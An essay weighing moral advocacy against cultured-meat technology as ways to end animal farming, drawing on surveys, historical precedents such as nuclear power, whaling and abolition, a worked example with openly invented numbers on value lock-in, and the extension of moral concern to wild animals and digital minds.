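Compassion for animals doesn't reliably lead people to favour cultured meat. The University of Edinburgh's *Morals are key to views on lab-grown meat* describes a survey of more than 1,800 adults in the United States and Germany. People who valued purity tended to dislike cultured meat, but those who valued avoiding harm did not consistently favour it. Harris found that people who prefer natural things were more opposed to animal farming, but earlier studies had found them less interested in cultured meat. Some of the people most receptive to moral advocacy may therefore be among the least likely to buy cultured meat.

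Reese's advice to keep a moral message has since been partly tested. In *Animal sentience messages outperform health safety messages in promoting cultivated meat*, Wang, Kiminiūtė, Basso and colleagues (2026) showed British participants a message about either animals' capacity to feel or the product's health and safety. Acceptance was higher with the message about animals, both among 870 pet owners and in a representative sample of 1,227. The effect was small, accounting for about half a per cent of the variation in the second sample, and it did not appear among people without pets. Because every participant saw a message, the experiments can't show whether either message works better than none. Still, they give some support to Reese over the companies, which were moving away from talk of animal welfare when the same team interviewed people in the industry.

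Welfare laws can also help a substitute without persuading its buyers, by making the animal product more expensive. Mohorčich (2017), in *What Can Nuclear Power Teach us about the Institutional Adoption*, cites an estimate that California's hen-housing rules raised egg prices there by about 22 per cent between December 2014 and September 2016.

### Genetically modified food and nuclear power

European resistance to genetically modified food shows how much damage a hostile public can do to a food technology. Between 1996 and 1999, farmers worldwide expanded their plantings of genetically modified crops from 1.7 million to 39.9 million hectares. *Cell-cultured meat* (Mohorčich and Reese, 2019) reports that over the same period, opposition rose from 46 to 65 per cent in France, from 33 to 51 per cent in Britain and from 51 to 81 per cent in Greece. By 2019, Europeans could legally grow only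 one such crop, a type of maize.

Public opposition did not keep genetically modified crops out of the food supply altogether. Mallinson and Barker (2018) counted some 60 that the European Union licensed for import as food or animal feed. In the United States, restaurant chains worried about campaigns against their chips, and farmers dropped the modified potato, but oil and syrup from modified crops became common in processed food. Opposition was most effective where a company with a brand to protect could refuse an ingredient that customers would recognise, and customers would easily recognise cultured meat.

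American regulators were also more lenient from the start, so public opinion was not the only cause. The history is also about hostility to a product, so it is weak evidence on whether sympathy for animals would speed a product's adoption. It does suggest that developers should not rely on rebuttals. Mohorčich and Reese concluded that promoting a technology's benefits works better than answering its critics, and in the meatball experiment, three articles defending cultured meat had no effect, while a few rude comments did.

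France adopted nuclear power with very little persuasion. Oil prices quadrupled between October 1973 and January 1974, when France depended on imported oil for about three quarters of its energy. In March 1974 the prime minister, Pierre Messmer, announced 80 reactors without public debate. The state built 59, and nuclear power's share of electricity rose from about 4 per cent in 1970 to 78 per cent in 2015. The American government planned 1,000 reactors, but the country never had more than 112. The United States had more oil of its own, and local opponents could put political pressure on the government, while the centralised French state largely ignored such pressure at home.

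Polls usually found about 60 per cent of the French in favour of nuclear power. That support may have made the programme easier, or people may have grown used to reactors they already had. Either way, an import crisis and a determined government brought about the programme, which no campaign had done. Advocates of cultured meat might look for a country that imports much of its meat and worries about supply, though a government can build power stations far more easily than it can change what people eat.

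### Horses, whales and sugar

The car is the favourite precedent of people who back food technology. The United States had about 26 million horses and mules around 1920 and about 3 million by 1960, and hardly anyone bought a car or tractor out of concern for horses. A better machine can therefore end most use of an animal without a moral campaign. It is much less clear that the change made people kinder to animals. Britain passed a law against cruelty to horses and cattle in 1822, and Americans founded their first society for the prevention of cruelty to animals in 1866, decades before cheap cars. Owners also sent many of the unwanted horses to slaughter. The precedent may also fit meat poorly, because people used horses for transport, whereas many people want meat for its own sake.

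Whaling is a weaker precedent for technology ending an animal industry than it seems. People often credit kerosene with saving the whales because it replaced whale oil in lamps during the nineteenth century, but the sociologist Richard York argued in *Why Petroleum Did Not Save the Whales* (2017) that whalers killed far more of them in the twentieth. Engines let ships catch faster species, and manufacturers found new uses for the oil, including margarine. Most countries stopped commercial whaling only after an international moratorium took effect in 1986, by which time whalers had destroyed many of the stocks.

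York's history shows that replacing one use of an animal need not reduce the total killed. It doesn't prove that substitutes are useless, since kerosene did take over the lamp trade and later substitutes probably made the moratorium easier to accept. Cultured meat could also fail to reduce the number of animals killed if it only met growing demand. One person in the industry told Wang and colleagues that "we're not replacing animal protein so much as complementing it".

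Advocates cite British abolition as a precedent, but historians have long disputed its cause. Eric Williams argued in *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944) that Britain gave up slavery once the West Indian sugar colonies had lost their economic importance. On that account, the moral campaign succeeded when abolition required little economic sacrifice, which favours the technology route. Seymour Drescher replied in *Econocide* (1977) that the slave system was still valuable and growing when Parliament banned the slave trade in 1807. If so, Britain acted against its economic interest, and mass petitioning deserves much of the credit.

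Drescher's argument about 1807 is the more convincing one, and it is the strongest historical evidence that a moral movement can defeat a profitable industry without waiting for a cheaper substitute. But enslaved people also fought for their own freedom, and their revolts made slavery harder to maintain, while farmed animals can't organise a revolt. British consumers also never had to give up sugar, and after 1846 Parliament even cut the duties on slave-grown sugar from Cuba and Brazil. A ban on animal farming would take away the product itself, unless there were already another way to make it.

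## What the choice means for the long-term future

British emancipation has lasted almost two centuries. Reese wanted a change in the treatment of animals that would last much longer, and he appealed to the distant future to argue for advocacy. He argued that money for food technology mostly makes the change come sooner (speed), while money for moral advocacy can affect whether it ever comes (direction).

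### Speed and direction

Technical knowledge seldom disappears unless society collapses or a government destroys research. Reese, quoted by the Sentience Institute, added that people pursue inventions for profit, out of curiosity and to help others, so someone will probably develop any technology that is physically possible. Michael Dello-Iacovo gives the light bulb as an example in his 2022 Sentience Institute essay on how animal farming might end. Joseph Swan was working on a bulb with carbonised paper filaments in 1860, well before Thomas Edison's success in the 1870s, so without Edison the world might have waited only a few more years for the light bulb.

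On this view, a donor who funds research on cultured meat makes it arrive sooner, but after the date when it would have arrived anyway, the world is the same with or without the gift. Attitudes toward animals can get worse as well as better, and there is less profit in improving them than in developing cultured meat. If nobody campaigns for animals, people may never change their minds.

The first half of this argument depends on cheap cultured meat being possible. In a 2018 talk with Kieran Greig, Reese's co-founder Kelly Witwicki also relied on the inefficiency of growing whole animals, but allowed that cultured meat might take 100 or even 1,000 years to become cheaper. A technology that arrives in 1,000 years would not help any of the animals farmed before then.

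The second half depends on whether advocates can change the course of history. If wealth and education would widen the moral circle anyway, advocacy, too, would only change how soon that happens. A review by Jamie Harris found no good evidence that this trend is any more or less open to chance and deliberate effort than other social trends. Protest movements in general have a mixed record. Of 53 American groups that challenged the status quo between 1800 and 1945, William Gamson found that 20 won both acceptance from their opponents and gains for the people they represented, while 22 collapsed without winning either.

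### An example with invented numbers

Suppose a grant to food technology would end animal farming one year sooner, while a grant of the same size to moral advocacy would raise the chance that it ever ends by 0.5 percentage points. These figures and all the rates below are invented. For simplicity, the calculation treats every year without animal farming as equally valuable and ignores the wait before either grant takes effect.

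The technology grant is worth one year without farming. The advocacy grant is worth, on average, 0.005 of a year without farming in each year that follows. Its total equals the technology grant's after 1 ÷ 0.005 = 200 years and keeps growing for as long as humanity lasts.

Now suppose that attitudes slip back and the advocacy gain shrinks by 1 per cent a year. Its total value is then

*0.005 + 0.005 × 0.99 + 0.005 × 0.99² + … = 0.5*

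However long humanity lasts, the advocacy grant never adds up to more than half a year, so it never catches up.

The answer changes again if there may be a value lock-in, an event after which a society's values become very hard to change. Writers on the subject usually have artificial intelligence in mind, since an AI system that made society's main decisions might go on applying the values of the time when it took over. Dello-Iacovo adds the settlement of other star systems, because nobody on Earth could easily change what such distant colonies did. Suppose that lock-in has a 1 per cent chance of happening each year, and that it preserves whatever remains of the advocacy gain. Lock-in and decay are then equally fast, and on average half of the gain survives. After *t* years, the expected gain in percentage points is

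*0.25 + 0.25e^(−0.02t)*

This adds up to one full year without animal farming after about 350 years, or after about 1,300 years if the yearly chance of lock-in were only 0.1 per cent.

A donor who cares only about the next century should prefer the technology grant in all of these cases, because by then the advocacy grant has gained at most half a year. But Witwicki pointed out that if cultured meat is still several decades from a competitive price, a donor with a short horizon may get nothing from the technology, and advocacy may be the better choice.

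### Arriving before the lock-in

Lock-in also gives the technology grant a permanent value, which the calculations above leave out. Suppose farming would continue indefinitely if lock-in came before the new foods did. Bringing the foods forward by a year then makes a permanent difference if lock-in would have happened during that year. The chance of this is about 1 per cent if the foods are almost ready, and about 0.6 per cent if they are fifty years away, since lock-in may well have happened by then.

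Both figures exceed the 0.25 points that remain of the advocacy gain, so technology could be the better choice even over the very long run. But the foods must also end farming once they arrive. If their timely arrival raised the chance of that by only 40 percentage points, the gain from foods fifty years away would be 0.6 × 0.4, or about 0.25 points, and the two grants would have about the same permanent effect. Peacock's evidence on plant-based meat is a reason not to assume much more than 40 points without better products.

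Anthis and Paez (2021), which Reese wrote with the philosopher Eze Paez, concedes that speeding up moral change can also alter its direction if it affects the values people hold when lock-in happens. The distinction between speed and direction is therefore much less useful to someone who expects lock-in soon.

Such a person might also choose different projects. Witwicki suggested campaigning for legal personhood for some animals, or quickly putting cheap cultured chicken nuggets on sale instead of waiting until someone can grow a whole bird with bones. Greig worried that aggressive campaigns might do harm in the short term. *Animal advocates should respond to transformative AI maybe arriving soon* recommends that people who think they can't influence the course of AI seek fast, well-evidenced gains rather than speculative laws that might take years to produce results. That advice also counts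 against slow laboratory research.

AI may also do much of the laboratory work. *TAI-driven clean meat won't solve the problem* predicts that AI-driven research will probably produce a technological roadmap to cultured meat within about 15 years ("TAI" is transformative AI, meaning systems that would change society on the scale of the industrial revolution). It argues that this is unlikely to end factory farming, and proposes working now on legal bans and with religious groups. If that is right, a donor who funds an extra year of laboratory progress achieves less than in 2018, and public acceptance matters more.

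People disagree about whether acceptance will be a problem. In a discussion of *AI probably won't make factory farms obsolete*, one animal advocate said that effective altruists outside the field tend to be almost certain that advanced AI will end factory farming, while most of those inside it see an unacceptable risk that it will continue. The advocate admitted that people in the field may be biased towards thinking their work still matters, but those people have also seen more of how stubbornly people prefer meat.

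### Who else would do the work

Greig extended the point about private money to people's work. A cultured-meat company can replace advocates with scientists who don't care about animals, but very few people will campaign for chickens unless they care about them. Advocates should therefore do the work that mainly requires caring about animals.

Witwicki replied that advocates might be the only people motivated enough to start a company that investors would later take over. The record of open research offers some support for such early efforts. In a review that the Sentience Institute quotes, Greig reported the prevailing view that openly published work from the 1990s played an important role in the plant-based burgers that came two decades later. Companies have an incentive to keep their findings secret.

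Replaceability also depends on investors staying interested. In 2018 it was reasonable to expect them to pay for most of the development of cultured meat. Investment collapsed after 2021, so a donor is now less likely to be paying for something a company would have funded anyway. The argument is weaker than when Greig made it, though still sound for products close to sale.

### Whether moral progress can go far enough

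Greig and Witwicki thought that technology might change people's values, which experiments have so far neither confirmed nor ruled out. If it does, then technology, like advocacy, changes the direction of the long-term future, and its gains may last longer than a campaign's because the technology is unlikely to disappear. The Sentience Institute adds that ending farming early would free today's advocates for other causes, which would be especially valuable if this is a golden age of animal advocacy. *A pessimistic perspective on animal welfare social change* expresses doubt that cultured meat will lead to much moral progress.

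The institute's list includes a more basic worry, that the moral circle may never take in beings who bring the powerful no benefit. Witwicki compared such beings to children who would never grow up. If the circle has such a limit, campaigns for chickens would face constant resistance, and the 1 per cent decay in the example above might be much too low. Greig found the idea too speculative to affect his view.

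Some historical evidence supports the worry. Anthis and Paez note that some societies now care less about their dead ancestors than they once did, and that some Roman philosophers included all animals in discussions of natural rights, while modern philosophers left them out. They also distinguish what people say about animals from how they treat them. People in some societies now express more concern for animals than they used to, but with the growth of factory farming, they treat them worse.

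Still, usefulness can't fully explain whom societies protect. Rich societies spend heavily on people with severe dementia, who will never repay the cost. The powerful may support this partly because they expect to need the same care one day, but that can't explain laws against cruelty to cattle. Moral concern may have a limit, but not necessarily where Witwicki feared.

Campaigns for new values may also provoke rival campaigns. In *Against moral advocacy*, Christiano (2013) argued that changing society's long-term values would not be a particularly desirable goal even if it were possible. Michael Dickens, whom the Sentience Institute quotes, compared trying to change values to a zero-sum game in which each side spends money to cancel the other's efforts. On his website, Reducing Suffering, Brian Tomasik had earlier defended spreading values, but he came to find the case for compromise more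 persuasive. He now objects to campaigns that merely promote the campaigner's own values, but not to arguments that help people discover what they really care about.

The risk of provoking opponents is a reason to choose campaigns carefully, but hardly a reason to prefer technology. An undercover film that shows people something they would object to passes Tomasik's test. Animals cannot take part in a compromise, so a truce between human factions could leave them out. Technology also provokes opposition, including the American bans on cultivated meat.

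### How farming ends, and whether it stays ended

Dello-Iacovo compared a future in which moral change ends animal farming with one in which cheaper food does. He thought the present path was mainly technological, but he leaned towards thinking that a moral one would have better long-term effects.

His first concern was that farming might return. A society that gave up meat only because the substitutes were cheaper or healthier could take it up again if prices or medical advice changed. He cites survey data on motives, in which people could give more than one:

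| Motive | Former vegetarians and vegans | Current vegetarians and vegans |
|---|---|---|
| Health | 58% | 69% |
| Protecting animals | 27% | 68% |
| Environment | 22% | 59% |

Concern for animals is much more common among people who have kept to the diet, which fits Dello-Iacovo's view. But concern for the environment is also much more common among them, and they give more reasons of every kind. Some people also start for their health and come to care about animals later, as he acknowledges, and a whole society might do the same.

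He calls the return of old attitudes or practices "rubber banding" and illustrates it with an imaginary cage-free campaign. If the industry put hens back in cages after six years, the campaign would have helped only the hens kept during those years. If hens stayed out of cages but the campaign stopped inspiring others abroad, it would keep doing the same amount of good each year. He notes that the best-known moral gains, such as the spread of the vote, have mostly lasted, but acknowledges that this evidence is skewed because people mainly remember the victories that survived.

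Laws can make gains harder to reverse. Dello-Iacovo advises advocates to turn company pledges into legislation while they have momentum. Companies that have already paid for cage-free barns have a reason to help, since a law would impose the same cost on their competitors. But legal protections can still be undone. The United States Supreme Court overturned Roe v. Wade, its 1973 ruling on abortion, in 2022, and Japan left the International Whaling Commission in 2019 and resumed commercial whaling. A series of modest laws may be safer than one ambitious law, because repealing them all would be harder.

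Dello-Iacovo also worried that if people stop farming animals only when the substitutes are better in every way, they may learn to wait for technology whenever a moral problem is inconvenient to solve. Some problems will have no technical solution, or none that arrives soon enough. Even cultured meat would not end other uses of animals, such as fur farming, just as the car did not end horse racing.

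One reader replied that societies do not follow precedent as a court does. Few people think about the decline of whaling when they decide what to eat, and politicians don't consult the history of the slave trade before they vote on farming. This is a good objection, and it greatly weakens the appeal to precedent. But a moral victory can influence later ones through the people who won it. William Wilberforce, who led the parliamentary campaign against the slave trade, also helped to found what became the Royal Society for the Prevention of Cruelty to Animals. A campaign against animal farming might likewise leave behind experienced organisers and laws that others could extend, while a price war between meat companies would leave far fewer of both.

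### Wild animals and the wrong message

The Sentience Institute estimates that there are between 10 trillion and 1,000 trillion wild birds, mammals, reptiles, amphibians and fish, at least 50 times its figure for farmed animals. Many of these wild animals suffer from hunger, disease and predators. If moral advocacy for farmed animals also led people to care about wild ones, that could be its largest benefit, at least until there are sentient machines.

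Whether concern for farmed animals carries over to wild animals may depend on what advocates say. Dello-Iacovo warns that a public persuaded to leave animals alone and preserve the environment might stop farming animals but refuse to help those starving in the wild. Many people already value nature above the individual animals in it. In a survey that the Sentience Institute cites, participants rated how much moral standing different entities deserve on a scale from 0 to 9. Chickens, fish and bees averaged 2.64, barely above plants at 2.52, while parts of the natural environment averaged 3.53.

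A campaign against animal farming based on arguments about forests and the climate could therefore widen this gap. A message about the suffering of individual animals fits the long-term argument better, though Dello-Iacovo notes that a crude version might lead people to interfere recklessly with ecosystems they don't understand. Advocates who choose the moral route for its long-term effects can't assume that every campaign against meat will have those effects.

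### From animals to digital minds

The long-term case also concerns beings who may not exist yet. In a 2018 essay for the Sentience Institute, Reese argued that humanity might spread to the stars and create vast numbers of sentient beings, whose treatment would depend on whether the moral circle included them. Some might be digital minds, computer systems with mental capacities such as emotion and self-awareness. Because software is easy to copy, there could be very many of them. Dello-Iacovo hoped that people who had learned to care about chickens would find it easier to care about machines, and that AI systems would acquire some of that concern from the society that built them.

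The evidence for such a link is mostly indirect. Anthis and Paez cite studies in which people who draw a sharp line between humans and animals also show more racial prejudice. The Sentience Institute cites research that found a strong connection between support for human rights and support for animal rights, both in individual attitudes and in the laws of American states. Neither finding involves machines, and both are correlations. A generous person may care about both refugees and chickens without one concern having caused the other.

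By June 2023, the Sentience Institute had shifted most of its research to digital minds and had no projects specifically on wild animal suffering, according to its *Our Perspective*. Pauketat (2026), in *2025 End of Year Summary*, confirmed the focus on digital minds, though the institute was still running its survey on animals and food. She reported that Americans' moral concern for AI had risen significantly between 2021 and 2023. The release of ChatGPT in late 2022 is a more likely cause than any campaign for farmed animals. Pauketat also listed a study of how people's interactions with robots in Japan affect their other attitudes, but she gave no results from it and no findings on whether concern for animals carries over to AI.

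Donors can now also support work on digital minds directly. *Digital minds in 2025* describes the Digital Sentience Consortium's funding call that year, the first large one for research and other work on AI consciousness and moral status. A donor who cares most about future digital minds would need a good reason to fund a campaign for hens instead. Donors who also care about the hens, and would count any benefit to digital minds as a bonus, have a better reason to choose moral advocacy in the hope that concern for animals will extend to digital minds.
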